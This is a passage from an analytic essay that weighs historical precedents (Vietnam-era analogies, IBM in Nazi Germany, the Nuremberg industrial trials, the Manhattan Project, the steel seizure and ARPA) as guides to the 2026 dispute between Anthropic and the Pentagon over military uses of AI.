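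The 7.4-point gain is measured against giving no reason at all. In their third experiment, Blair and colleagues also compared the Munich precedent with two other reasons. It won more approval than an appeal to the president's gut feeling, but no more than a recommendation from experts in the State and Defense Departments. Part of the benefit may therefore come from offering any respectable reason. Precedents also improved respondents' views of the president's personal qualities, such as competence and knowledge of history, by 14.2 points, but raised the share who expected the policy to succeed by only 7.8. A speaker who knows some history can impress listeners without teaching them much about whether the two cases are alike.

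The journal version, *Historical Analogies and Public Support for Foreign Policy Action* (2026), reaches the same main conclusions. Blair and colleagues acknowledge that most earlier experiments had found weak effects or none. They also measured respondents' knowledge of foreign policy, but the only group difference they report is between supporters of different parties, and only for one precedent, the Bosnian War. This fits poorly with Ghilani's finding that precedents mainly sway less informed people, although Blair and colleagues measured approval while Ghilani measured forecasts.

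None of these scenarios involved AI. If Ghilani and colleagues are right, precedents should be unusually persuasive in AI policy, because few people know what a military AI contract contains or how a model refuses a request. But that prediction extrapolates from a small effect. A safer estimate is that a precedent shifts a general audience's opinion by a few percentage points, and sometimes not at all.

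### Korea, Munich and Dien Bien Phu

Survey respondents have a minute or two to consider a crisis and no responsibility for it, whereas officials may argue about one for months, and a few of them can commit a country to war. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong used interviews and declassified documents to study how President Lyndon Johnson's administration decided to fight in Vietnam in 1965.

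Khong argues that officials use precedents to think as well as to persuade. A precedent helps them define the situation, judge how much is at stake and see what they might do. It also helps them evaluate their options by suggesting how likely each is to succeed, whether it is morally right and what could go wrong. One past event can therefore supply a diagnosis, a policy and a reason for confidence in it, which is convenient for people who are short of time.

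In 1965, the precedents pointed in different directions. Munich suggested that the stakes were enormous, because aggressors who get what they want will demand more. Korea suggested that intervention could work, because the United States had gone to war in 1950 to defend South Korea against the communist North and had preserved it as a separate state. But China entered that war when American-led forces advanced toward its border, so Korea was also a reason for caution.

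The third precedent was France's defeat in 1954, when Vietnamese forces captured the French base at Dien Bien Phu and France gave up its rule in Indochina. George Ball, the under secretary of state, warned Johnson that the United States could fail in Vietnam as France had.

Johnson's advisers considered options that ranged from withdrawal to very heavy bombing of North Vietnam. He chose a middle course of gradually increasing bombing, followed by a large ground force in the South. Khong's main argument is that the Korean precedent explains this choice. Munich, or a general wish to contain communism, can explain why Johnson fought, but not why he didn't fight much harder from the start. Korea implied both that American troops could save the South and that attacking the North too hard might bring in China.

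Officials did examine the differences between the cases. Ball pointed out that South Korea had had a stable government and had faced an open invasion across a border, and that neither was true of South Vietnam. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, answered Ball's French precedent in the same way, saying that France had been a colonial power fighting with a divided public at home. Each man argued that the other side's precedent depended on a condition that was missing in 1965. The method was sensible, but it could not settle the matter while they disagreed about which conditions had decided the earlier wars.

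### Reasons found afterwards

One objection is that leaders choose a policy first and look for a precedent later. E-International Relations' *History, Learning, and International Relations* points out that political actors invoke lessons to sell policies they already favor for other reasons, and occasionally rewrite the history to fit. Some American supporters of military intervention, for example, argued after the defeat in Vietnam that the war had been winnable.

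Mumford (2015), in *Parallels, prescience and the past*, argues that using precedents to defend positions already held has become more common since the attacks of September 11, 2001. Supporters of the Iraq War compared Saddam Hussein with Hitler, while opponents compared the war with Vietnam, and in Mumford's view both were mostly defending ideological positions. But his evidence consists of examples, and he acknowledges that politicians did the same in the 1950s. Without a count of how leaders used precedents in each period, it is hard to know whether the practice has grown.

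Khong replies that officials also cited precedents in secret memoranda and closed meetings, where they had no public to persuade. If precedents were only for show, we would expect to find them mainly in speeches. He also argues that the particular option Johnson chose closely matched the lesson of Korea. A president who only wanted to justify war could have used Munich to defend almost any level of force.

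The first part of this reply is weaker than it looks, because people try to persuade each other in private too. Mumford quotes a letter that the British prime minister Anthony Eden sent to President Dwight Eisenhower during the Suez crisis of 1956, comparing the Egyptian leader Gamal Abdel Nasser with Hitler. Eden badly wanted American support, and Ball and Bundy were likewise competing to convince Johnson. Private records can therefore rule out that an analogy was a performance for the public, but it may still have been chosen to persuade colleagues.

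The match between the precedent and the chosen option is better evidence, since an official who only wants a slogan has little reason to follow a precedent in such detail. But a president who feared both losing South Vietnam and fighting China might have taken the middle course without thinking of Korea. The archives make it likely that Korea shaped how officials weighed their options, but they don't show what Johnson would have done without the Korean War.

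People can also share a precedent and disagree about its lesson. Mumford, drawing on the journalist Bob Woodward, describes a National Security Council meeting on the day after the September 11 attacks. President George W. Bush was frustrated that everyone was thinking about the Gulf War. He was thinking of Vietnam, and wanted to prepare the public for a long fight. Secretary of State Colin Powell also thought of Vietnam, because he saw no coherent strategic plan. For Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld, Vietnam was a reason not to pause the bombing. Each found support for a different concern in the same war, as we would expect if the concern sometimes comes before the precedent.

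In a current debate, the order of events is a useful clue to whether a precedent influenced an official's judgment. If she was already citing it while the options were open, and changed her recommendation when a colleague showed that the cases differed, it probably influenced her. If she mentioned it only after announcing the decision, we learn little from it about why she made that decision, though her argument may still be a good one.

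### Which events come to mind

Even a sincere official can only use the precedents she thinks of. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis tried to explain why some events come to mind more readily than others. In Mumford's summary of his main reasons, politicians tend to draw on what they experienced firsthand. Major events also influence a whole generation, as Vietnam influenced Americans who became politically aware around 1970, and soldiers and politicians look to the last war for lessons. Mumford adds events so notorious that everyone knows a version of them, and Munich is the standard example. Levy (1994), in *Learning and foreign policy*, notes that Truman invoked it over Korea, Eden over Suez and Kennedy during the Cuban Missile Crisis.

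According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *How to Learn Lessons from History* (2001), people rely on their formative adult experience and the most recent event that seems similar, which gives them "a very small historical sample." In Jervis's account, they also tend to learn how an event ended without looking closely at its causes, which they would need to understand to make a useful comparison.

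Surveys about war with Iraq support part of this account. In *Historical analogies, generational effects, and attitudes toward war*, Howard Schuman and Cheryl Rieger found that a person's generation significantly affected whether they saw the Second World War or Vietnam as the more relevant comparison. The comparison people chose was strongly related to whether they supported the war, but their generation was only weakly related to their support. Many people may have made up their minds about the war first and then chosen the comparison that suited their view. Or generation may have been only one of many influences on the choice of comparison, so it had little effect on support for the war.

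People also remember some outcomes better than others. *For Those Condemned to Study the Past*, a report on the psychology of historical judgment, warns that people may recall recent or lurid events more easily and that dwelling on failures makes failure seem more common than it was. People can therefore select cases by their outcome without intending to mislead. For example, someone trying to recall how armies have treated their suppliers will think of scandals, because armies that kept their promises gave nobody a reason to write about them. Blair and colleagues also expected past failures to be more persuasive than successes. They described the American intervention in Bosnia as a failure to some respondents and as a success to others, but found no evidence of this difference. Failures may therefore be easier to remember but no more persuasive once someone mentions them.

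There are many alternatives to the first comparison that comes to mind. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who works on AI governance, collected 55 analogies for AI in *AI Is Like…* (2023). Some describe what AI is, such as a brain or an alien mind. Others describe how people might relate to it, such as a tool or an animal, or what it is for, such as a weapon or an adviser. Most compare AI with a kind of thing rather than a past event, but they still influence which events seem relevant. Someone who thinks of AI as a weapon will probably recall the atomic bomb and ask who should control it. Someone who thinks of it as an adviser might recall how the law came to protect what people tell their doctors and lawyers. That history is relevant to Anthropic because users tell its product so many private things, but it is not among the four precedents that people cited most in the dispute over the company.

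## Wartime industry: from IBM in Nazi Germany to Detroit

Jervis thought that people remember how an event ended better than what caused it. If he was right, comparisons with IBM need particular care. The ending, the murder of six million Jews, is well known. What the company did, what its managers knew and how much difference its machines made are separate questions, and historians disagree most about the last.

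### IBM's German subsidiary

Herman Hollerith, the American inventor whose business became IBM, designed machines that sorted and counted punched cards. Each card could stand for a person, and each hole for a fact such as age, occupation or religion. In 1910 Hollerith licensed a German company, Dehomag, to build and lease the machines. IBM took control of Dehomag after the First World War, when hyperinflation had made German businesses cheap.

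Nazi Germany leased several thousand of these machines, according to *An eager vendor in deadly computations*, a Christian Science Monitor account of the case against IBM. Officials used them in population surveys that counted and classified German Jews. The historian David Cesarani writes in Times Higher Education that the machines also helped sort people for sterilization and that the army used them to prepare for war. IBM's head, Thomas J. Watson, visited Germany regularly and accepted a medal from Hitler in 1937. He returned it in June 1940, after Germany attacked Western Europe, but fought to keep IBM's German subsidiary and its profits.

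The journalist Edwin Black brought this history to a wide public in his 2001 book, *IBM and the Holocaust*. In an article with the same title, Black (2021) accepts that Nazi murder squads would have killed hundreds of thousands of Jews even without IBM. He claims that IBM's machines made killing on an industrial scale possible by helping the Nazis register people and schedule the trains that took them to the camps.

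Part of Black's evidence is a comparison between the Netherlands and France under German occupation. In the Netherlands, the Germans used punched-card registration and deported most of the Jewish population. In France, the official who ran the system never delivered the lists, and the Germans deported a much smaller share. Friedländer, a leading historian of the Holocaust, objects in the review *Was IBM Good For the Jews?* (2001) that foreign Jews in France fared far worse than French Jews, most of whom escaped. If the missing lists had saved people, they should have protected both groups. Cesarani adds that the two occupations differed in character, terrain and timing.

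Friedländer also doubts that IBM's machines mattered much in Eastern Europe. The Germans processed a census of Warsaw's Jews within two days in 1939, probably by machine, but the police who rounded up 6,000 people a day in 1942 did not need sorted lists. In most of Eastern Europe, the occupiers simply ordered Jews to report to a certain place, and they did. But in Germany and the territories it annexed, lists that officials compiled with the machines were probably the basis for the deportations.

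Historians also disagree about what Watson should have known. Cesarani accuses Black of "backshadowing," or judging people as though they should have foreseen what happened next. In 1935, for example, Britain signed a naval agreement with Hitler, and 10,000 Jewish refugees went back to Germany. But some charges don't depend on hindsight. Friedländer accepts that Watson carried on even after it became clear that the machines were helping the regime register its victims, and Cesarani finds "shocking evidence" that IBM in America went on supplying punched cards to Nazi Europe during the war.

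There is therefore strong evidence that IBM knowingly profited from a persecuting government, but much weaker evidence that it knew of a plan for extermination or that the Holocaust would have been much smaller without the company. No court has decided whether IBM was complicit, so we have to turn to German companies for court verdicts on wartime suppliers.

### Who knew about the gas

Bruno Tesch owned a Hamburg firm that arranged supplies of Zyklon B, a poison gas for killing lice and other vermin. The SS used it to murder people at Auschwitz and other camps. In March 1946 a British military court tried Tesch, his deputy Karl Weinbacher and his senior technician Joachim Drosihn for supplying the gas "well knowing" how the SS would use it. The prosecution said deliveries to Auschwitz reached nearly two tons a month in early 1944, according to *The Zyklon B Case*, a report of the trial.

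All three men denied knowing. A former bookkeeper testified that he had read Tesch's report of a meeting with army leaders, at which Tesch proposed killing Jews with the gas and offered to train the SS. A stenographer said Tesch had told her that the gas was killing people, and that he had seemed as shocked as she was. The prosecution had no comparable evidence against Weinbacher and asked the court to infer his knowledge from his position, since he ran the firm while Tesch traveled for up to 200 days a year.

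The court sentenced Tesch and Weinbacher to death and acquitted Drosihn. Its legal adviser had said that Drosihn could not be guilty, whatever he knew, if he could neither influence nor prevent the deliveries. Tesch's lawyer had argued without success that selling a product with legitimate uses was not a war crime. His later plea for mercy, on the ground that the SS would have found another way, also failed.

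Directors of the chemical company IG Farben faced a similar accusation at Nuremberg but were acquitted of it. Farben owned 42.5 percent of Degesch, the company that sold Zyklon B, and three of the defendants sat on Degesch's board. The judges reasoned in *The IG Farben Trial* (US Military Tribunal Nuremberg, 1948) that even someone who knew of large shipments to concentration camps might not have guessed their purpose, because crowded and dirty camps needed insecticide. Degesch's manager, who had learned the truth in 1943 and been threatened with death if he revealed it, testified that the directors did not know. The judges also found that the board had little influence over how he ran the company.

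The cases against Weinbacher and the Farben directors both relied on circumstantial evidence. Weinbacher ran his firm day to day, while the directors attended infrequent meetings and received uninformative reports. That difference probably explains much of why the courts reached different conclusions, although two courts can also weigh similar evidence differently.

### Arming Germany and using slave labor

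American tribunals also tried the leaders of Farben and Krupp, the steel and arms manufacturer, on broader charges. The figures here come from the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Subsequent Nuremberg Proceedings, Case #6, The IG Farben Case* and its page on Krupp, *Subsequent Nuremberg Proceedings, Case #10*.

| | IG Farben | Krupp |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants tried | 23 | 12 |
| Guilty of at least one charge | 13 | 11 |
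| Acquitted of everything | 10 | 1 |
| Aggressive war and conspiracy | None guilty | Charges dismissed |
| Plunder of occupied countries | 9 guilty | 6 guilty, of 10 charged |
| Slave labor | 5 guilty | 11 guilty |
| Prison sentences | 1½ to 8 years | 2 to 12 years, mostly cut to time served |

No defendant in either case went to prison for arming Germany. The Farben judges found no proof that the defendants knew they were preparing for a war of aggression. They also refused to treat supporting the war, once it had begun, as a crime. If industrialists were guilty of that, the judges wrote, so were farmers who grew more food for the army and housewives who saved fat for munitions. In *United States v Krupp* (1948), Judge H. C. Anderson noted with approval that the prosecutors had conceded that the arms trade was no more inherently unlawful than being a soldier or a diplomat.

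The convictions were for taking other people's factories and using forced workers. In both cases the companies wronged particular people directly, unlike a supplier whose customer uses its product to do harm. The Zyklon B trial is a closer model for a company that sells a product. The labor charges are more useful for what the judges said about pressure from the state.

### When the state leaves no choice

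The defendants pleaded necessity, saying that the government had set their production quotas and assigned them forced workers, and that they would have been severely punished for refusing. In the Farben case the judges largely believed them. They wrote that there was credible evidence that Hitler would have welcomed the chance to make an example of a Farben leader.

The judges in the Farben trial held that an order excuses someone only if it leaves him no moral choice. It does not excuse him if he helped to bring the order about, went beyond what it required or acted on his own initiative. They took the point about initiative from the earlier trial of the steel magnate Friedrich Flick. That court convicted Flick and a colleague, Bernhard Weiss, because they had obtained a bigger quota for freight cars than the government had asked of them, and Russian prisoners of war to build the cars. It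 accepted the plea of four others at the firm that they had acted under orders. Farben had chosen the Auschwitz site for its synthetic rubber plant partly because the nearby camp could provide workers.

Judge Paul Hebert thought his colleagues on the Farben tribunal had been too lenient with the defendants. In his dissent, which the Mazal Library reproduces, he concluded that Farben had willingly cooperated in the slave labor program as a matter of policy. The Krupp tribunal similarly found that the firm had shown an "ardent desire" for forced labor, so the government had not overpowered anyone's will. The judges added that the worst likely punishment for disobeying was that Alfried Krupp would lose his plant and the others their jobs, which was not enough to justify what the defendants did to their workers.

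### Knowledge, purpose and contribution

Lawyers who assess complicity usually ask how much the accused helped and what he knew or intended. The usual standard for help is practical assistance that had a substantial effect on the crime. Legal systems differ on whether the accused must have acted with purpose or whether knowledge is enough. A shopkeeper who sells a crowbar to someone he knows to be a burglar has knowledge, but he lacks purpose unless he wants the burglary to succeed, perhaps because he will get a share of the proceeds.

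The Hamburg court's test was knowledge, but American courts later chose purpose in lawsuits under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in US courts over certain violations of international law. The choice matters a great deal for companies because they rarely care what a customer does as long as it pays. Weinbacher, whom the Hamburg court condemned for what he knew, might well have escaped under a purpose test.

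IBM benefited from this stricter test when Black South Africans sued it for helping the apartheid government strip them of their nationality. *Appellants' Opening Brief*, from Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, alleges that IBM planned and carried out this help from the United States, and bid on contracts that had no other purpose. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported the plaintiffs with a brief arguing that IBM's New York headquarters had aided and abetted apartheid (EFF 2015).

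The federal appeals court in New York ruled against the plaintiffs in *Balintulo v. Ford Motor Co*. Writing for the court, Cabranes (2015) explained that they had to show that relevant conduct took place inside the United States and that IBM acted with the purpose of assisting the abuses. According to Courthouse News, the judges accepted that identity documents like those IBM allegedly produced were "an essential component" of racial separation, but they read the complaint as showing, at most, that IBM knew its work might help. They also held, according to Justia's summary of the case (2015), that bidding unsuccessfully for such a contract does not violate international law.

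The plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court whether a helper must share the wrongdoer's purpose to be liable, in a petition that Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic has posted. The Court declined to hear the case in 2016. In a later case, members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China persecutes, accused the American company Cisco of knowingly building technology to track them. On June 23, 2026, the Court held that the Alien Tort Statute gives victims no right to sue a company for aiding and abetting (White & Case, *U.S. Supreme Court closes the door on aiding-and-abetting liability*, 2026). Fox Business' *Supreme Court dismisses Falun Gong lawsuit accusing Cisco of helping China* reports that the vote was 6 to 3.

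The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* criticizes the decision for leaving victims without an effective remedy under federal law. The majority suggested that Congress, the president or international bodies might provide one. No court tried the facts about IBM's conduct in South Africa, so none of this establishes that the company behaved well there, and critics can't cite the plaintiffs' allegations as findings.

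### The argument against AI companies

At the end of February 2026, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon came to a head, the technology writer Anil Dash welcomed the company's refusal but objected to the praise for it. In *A Cookie for Dario?* (2026), he wrote that declining to enable war crimes is the least we should expect. He cited the technology that IBM supplied to Nazi Germany, called it the template for IBM's work in South Africa, and presented both as precedents for tech companies that now enable persecution.

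Dash does not state the link between the source case and the target case. He presumably means that data technology makes large-scale abuse easier, and that a company that supplies it to an abusive government shares the blame. He is more explicit about why he distrusts a promise to stay within the law. The administration had called its bombing of unidentified targets in international waters legal, and Dash considers those attacks crimes.

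The law applied at Nuremberg supports this last step, because it defined crimes against humanity as crimes whether or not they broke the law of the country where they took place. A supplier to the Nazi state could not have defended himself by pointing to an "any lawful use" clause. But the definition covers acts such as murder, enslavement and persecution, so it provides no general reason to distrust a government's reading of its own surveillance or procurement law.

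Other critics accuse AI companies of complicity without mentioning the Nazis. In *Garbage In, Carnage Out*, an article in *The Nation*, Futrelle (2026) argues that Anthropic joined the Trump administration's war effort willingly and knowingly. He thinks that requiring a human to approve each strike mostly protects the company's conscience, because people under pressure tend to approve whatever the machine suggests. He blames the use of Claude with Palantir's software for civilian deaths in Iran, including those at a girls' school in Minab, but the public record doesn't show what part, if any, Claude played in that strike.

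In *What does it mean when Big Tech goes to war?*, the campaign group Privacy International suspects that some cloud companies hoped to escape scrutiny for war crimes by not really knowing how customers used their services. This is a weakness in a test based on knowledge, because a supplier can escape blame by not looking. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it would be hard to convict of anything on a strict reading of the Hamburg court's test. A moral standard can reasonably be stricter and cover what a company could have found out before it signed.

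Neither Futrelle nor Privacy International needs the IBM comparison, because both base their arguments on what the companies sold, to whom and with what controls. This is some evidence that the Nazi comparison adds more rhetorical force than substance, at least when a critic has good facts about the present.

### The reply about democracy

The obvious reply to Dash is that the American armed forces are not the Nazi state. Amodei put this point positively in his statement refusing the Pentagon's terms. In a passage Futrelle quotes, he attaches "existential importance" to using AI to defend America and other democracies. On this view, IBM was guilty because of who its customer was, so an American company with an American customer has nothing to learn from its case.

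A critic can answer that complicity depends on how a product is used, not on which regime buys it. The German trials support this. Tesch's firm sold the same gas for disinfecting army barracks, and nobody charged him for that. Farben and Krupp armed Hitler and escaped conviction for it. Farben also supplied drugs to SS doctors, who deliberately infected prisoners with typhus and tested the drugs on them. The judges acquitted the managers involved, in part because the company had stopped supplying the doctors as soon as it suspected what they were doing. The customer in all these cases was the Nazi state, so the customer alone can't explain why some men were found guilty and others weren't.

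Democracies can also misuse an innocent product. In 1942 the US Census Bureau gave the army punched-card tabulations showing where Japanese Americans lived, which helped the army remove them to camps. That wrong was far smaller than the Holocaust, but it is a closer parallel to German officials' use of Dehomag's machines than anything Krupp made.

The regime still affects how likely a grave wrong is and who else might stop it. A supplier to Nazi Germany could not count on courts, newspapers or an opposition party to restrain the customer, while a supplier to the Pentagon can to some extent. The regime also affects what a company risks by refusing, and here the comparison is less favorable to companies today. Farben's leaders could plausibly say that they feared for their lives, whereas Anthropic risked contracts and revenue. The Krupp judges did not accept even the loss of an entire business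 as an excuse, so fear of a supply chain risk designation would be a poor defense for an AI company that helped with a crime.

### Detroit

So far the class contains only companies that worked for governments with terrible records, which Dash's critics could fairly call selection on the outcome. American industry armed the Allies, and most people honor it for that. Carmakers stopped building civilian cars in February 1942. Ford's Willow Run plant, outside Detroit, turned out more than 8,000 heavy bombers, and Chrysler ran a large tank factory nearby. The carmakers did this work willingly and were paid for it. IBM belongs on this list too because, as Cesarani notes, it served the Allies as readily as the Axis.

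Krupp and Chrysler both cooperated with a government at war, profited, and made products that killed people, so none of these facts can explain why we condemn Krupp and admire Chrysler. The table compares the cases on features that might explain the difference.

| Supplier | What the customer did with the help | Did the supplier know? | Could the supplier limit it? | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
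| Tesch and Weinbacher | Murdered prisoners | Yes, the court found | Yes | Hanged |
| Drosihn | Murdered prisoners | Disputed | Probably not | Acquitted |
| Farben's directors of Degesch | Murdered prisoners | Not proved | Hardly | Acquitted |
| Farben, supplying SS doctors | Experimented on prisoners | Not proved | Yes, and stopped | Acquitted |
| Farben and Krupp, arming Germany | Waged aggressive war | Not proved | Disputed | Not convicted |
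| Detroit's arms makers | Fought the Axis | Yes | To some extent | Never charged, widely honored |

Whether a supplier is to blame depends mostly on three conditions: the customer used the product for a grave wrong, the supplier knew how it was being used, and the supplier had enough control to withhold its help. Tesch and Weinbacher met all three. Detroit's manufacturers knew how their products were being used and perhaps could have withheld them, but most people think those products served a just cause, so the first condition was missing.

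The victors decided whom to put on trial, so the absence of charges against the American companies in the last row isn't a legal verdict. Judge Anderson recognized this problem. He quoted a scholar who warned that punishing mere preparation for war could make anyone a criminal, and who pointed to the weapons research then under way in the victorious countries. American bombers burned much of Tokyo in March 1945, killing roughly 100,000 people, most of them civilians. Someone who regards that as a crime has reason to ask what the companies that made the bombs knew. This objection changes which side particular cases fall on, but not the three conditions themselves. The conditions would be in more doubt if a court had convicted a supplier who didn't know, or who had no say over the supply.

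### Refusing a contract or refusing a use

This wider class of cases doesn't support a general rule against military contracts, since such a rule would have kept Detroit out of the war. It does support refusing particular uses when a supplier has good reason to expect a grave wrong and its help would matter. Anthropic's position roughly fits this pattern, since it allowed most military work and excluded two uses. But the history of IBM and Krupp doesn't settle whether those two uses are grave wrongs, so Anthropic's defenders have to argue for that separately.

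The IBM precedent fits the exclusion of mass surveillance better than the exclusion of fully autonomous weapons. Mass surveillance of Americans would involve assembling records about a population, which is what made Dehomag's machines dangerous. Amodei's main objection to fully autonomous weapons was that Claude isn't yet reliable enough, and he thought such weapons might eventually prove vital to national defense. That is a worry about a defective product, so the manufacturer of the ginger beer with the snail in it is a better comparison than IBM.

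A supplier may have to refuse a whole contract if it can't separate the harmful uses from the legitimate ones. Tesch could not sell Auschwitz gas for killing lice and also ensure that it wasn't used to kill people. Once he knew about the murders, the only way to avoid helping was to stop the deliveries. An AI company is in the same position if it learns that a customer is using its model for something comparable, can't see which requests serve that purpose and can't rely on the model to refuse them. Privacy International goes further and suggests that companies that can't write guardrails into their government contracts should perhaps not take such work. The German cases support that only where the company already has strong evidence of a grave wrong. Without such evidence, a reasonable precaution is a contract that prohibits the harmful use and lets the supplier end the contract if the customer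 breaks the terms.

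## Cold War defense research and state control of nuclear technology

Some Pentagon supporters think no government could accept such a contract for a technology as powerful as AI may become. Their main evidence is the atomic bomb, which American companies helped build without gaining any say over its use. The wider history of defense research is more mixed. Congress created a state monopoly over nuclear technology and later loosened it. A president seized the steel industry and had to give it back, a military agency paid for much of early computing, and two universities cut ties with laboratories that worked on weapons.

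### The companies behind the bomb

The US Army directed the Manhattan Project, the program to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, but private companies built and ran most of the plants. DuPont built reactors in Washington State to make plutonium, and Union Carbide ran a uranium plant in Tennessee that used equipment made by Chrysler.

DuPont did set terms. Because a Senate committee had investigated it in the 1930s for profiting from the First World War, it took a fee of only one dollar on top of its costs, gave up any patents and planned to leave the nuclear business after the Second World War. These terms concerned its money and reputation. DuPont did not ask to decide what the army did with the plutonium, so its case isn't evidence of how a government treats a contractor that makes such a demand.

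In June 1945, a group of scientists at the University of Chicago wrote the Franck Report, which urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place instead of using it on Japan without warning. The government bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki anyway. Martin and Halina conclude in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (2019) that technical specialists often have little influence over how others use what they build. *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (Common Dreams, 2026) draws nearly the opposite lesson for AI developers, that scientists have considerable influence and are responsible for how they use that influence.

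Both have some support. The scientists failed to prevent the bombing, but within a year they had helped defeat a bill that would have given military officers a large role in running atomic energy. They had more influence over the institutions Congress set up after the war than over the use of the weapon during it.

### From monopoly to licenses

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, in charge of nuclear technology. It gave the government ownership of all fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear explosion) and of nearly every plant that produced it. The Act also made information about making weapons secret, regardless of who had produced it. Companies continued to do much of the work as contractors in government plants, so the state had a monopoly on owning the technology and deciding its use, but not on building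 it.

In 1954 Congress loosened the monopoly to encourage a nuclear power industry. Companies could now own and run reactors with a license, although the government kept ownership of the fuel until the 1960s. The government also kept complete control of weapons.

This division was practical because a power station and a bomb need different materials. Uranium for a typical power reactor is enriched to a few percent and uranium for a weapon usually to about 90 percent, so inspectors can tell them apart. There is no such physical difference between an AI model that drafts letters for a hospital and one that helps to plan an airstrike, and they may be the same model. Someone who wants a 1946-style monopoly for AI therefore has to explain what would happen to its civilian users, and someone who prefers 1954-style licenses has to explain how an inspector would detect a forbidden use.

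### The steel mills

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, shortly after the Korean War began. The act lets the president require companies to accept defense orders and fill them before other orders. It is one of the laws Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic.

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running because steelworkers were about to strike. He claimed that his powers as president were enough, and did not rely on the Defense Production Act or on a 1947 labor law that would have let him seek a court order delaying the strike. In June the Supreme Court ruled against him by 6 to 3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's authority had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that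 neither authorized the seizure. The companies got their mills back, and the workers went on strike for more than seven weeks.

The steel case is probably the closest American precedent for a wartime government in conflict with a supplier it can't do without. But the government lost because Congress had not authorized the seizure, so the ruling would not protect a company if Congress passed a law to take it over. The dispute was also about wages and prices, and nobody in the industry objected to what the army did with the steel.

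It is unclear whether Hegseth could have used the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without its restrictions. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier can normally reject an order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something it doesn't supply. Anthropic could have argued that the two exclusions were regular terms for its military customers, and that a version of Claude retrained to drop them would be a new product. The government could have replied that it was ordering an existing product and that the exclusions existed only in the contract. Hegseth chose the supply chain risk designation instead, so no court had to decide this question.

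### ARPA and the campus laboratories

The Pentagon created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA) in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. From 1962, its computing office funded systems that let many people share one computer, early AI laboratories at MIT and Stanford, and the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. The office gave a few groups large grants and considerable freedom, and they published much of their work. The resulting technology was useful both to the Pentagon and outside it.

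People who cite ARPA as a model usually mean these successes. In 1983 the same agency started the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over a decade pursuing machine intelligence and fell well short of its goals. A fair count of state-funded computing programs would include that initiative along with the successes.

By the late 1960s, many students and professors wanted less military money on campus. On March 4, 1969, scientists at MIT held a one-day research stoppage to protest the misuse of science. In April, Stanford students spent nine days occupying a laboratory that did classified research on electronic warfare. In November, protesters picketed MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory, which designed guidance systems for nuclear missiles and the Apollo moon landings.

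Both universities made concessions. Stanford stopped the classified research at the occupied laboratory and separated from the Stanford Research Institute, a contract research organization, in 1970. MIT made the Instrumentation Laboratory independent in 1973 under the name of its founder, Charles Stark Draper, but kept its other large defense laboratory. Both separated organizations kept working for the Pentagon, and Draper's engineers later designed the guidance for Trident missiles. Many protesters had opposed separation for this reason and wanted the universities to keep the laboratories and turn them to civilian research.

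The protests therefore did more to change who did the work than to stop it. Similarly, the Pentagon turned to OpenAI in 2026 after breaking with Anthropic. Anthropic's refusal succeeded if its main aim was to avoid taking part in surveillance or autonomous killing, but preventing them would have required either a law or refusals from other suppliers too.

Even a university without a weapons laboratory may not be independent. *Strange Stability* (2026), an essay on a book of the same name by the Harvard historian Benjamin Wilson, describes Cold War experts who advised the government, campaigned for arms control in public and worked for weapons makers in private. Many had posts at universities or think tanks, so the public could learn little from their employers' names about who else was paying them.

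### From chip exports to a private nuclear power

The argument that connects this history to Anthropic began with a remark by its CEO, Dario Amodei, in January 2026, when the US government was moving to let the chipmaker Nvidia sell its H200 processors to China. Amodei called the idea crazy and said it was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea," according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026).

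Amodei argued that a government should not let companies sell a rival state something that would make that state much more dangerous. The technology writer M.G. Siegler points out in *AI Am Become Death* that this comparison likens the chips, not the AI, to nuclear weapons. Even if the comparison is good, we can't use it to decide on what terms the Pentagon should buy an AI model from an American company.

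Ben Thompson extended it to that question on March 2, three days after Hegseth announced the designation. In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, he argues that international law is fake because nobody can enforce it against a powerful state. In his view, relations between states depend on force, and nuclear weapons change what force can achieve. The United States can bomb Iran, he writes, but not North Korea. If AI becomes as powerful as nuclear weapons, a company that controls it and sets conditions on its use is building a base of power that could rival the American military. Thompson concludes that the government will not allow this, and will destroy Anthropic or remove Amodei unless the company accepts a subordinate position.

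Thompson's argument is weakest where it moves from relations between states to relations between a government and a company. Thompson thinks international law is weak because it has no enforcer, but American law has one. The government obeyed Judge Lin's injunction for months, even though it controlled the armed forces. Courts do depend on force in the end, as Thompson could reply, but the people who control that force generally obey court orders, and a forecast has to take that into account.

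Thompson also offers too narrow a choice. A government that doesn't like a supplier's terms can buy from someone else, fund a competitor, or ask Congress for a law. In 1954 Congress found a workable position between owning everything and leaving companies alone. By November 2026, with the case still in court, neither of the outcomes Thompson described had happened. This doesn't refute him, because he was writing about a future in which AI rivals military power, and he said current models obviously don't.

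Thompson also favors openly released models because he thinks the best defense against AI will be more AI. Few people would say this about nuclear weapons, so he seems to think the comparison holds only in part.

In an interview with the technology show TBPN, he acknowledged two differences between nuclear weapons and AI. Inspectors can track nuclear material more easily than software, and the government built the first nuclear weapons itself, while private companies are building AI and must sell it widely to recover their costs. Thompson compared AI companies with Intel in its early years. Intel co-founder Robert Noyce was willing to sell chips to the government but not to design chips for it, because the civilian market would be much larger. Government AI contracts are worth billions of dollars at most, by Thompson's estimate, while the industry's capital spending is approaching $1 trillion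 a year.

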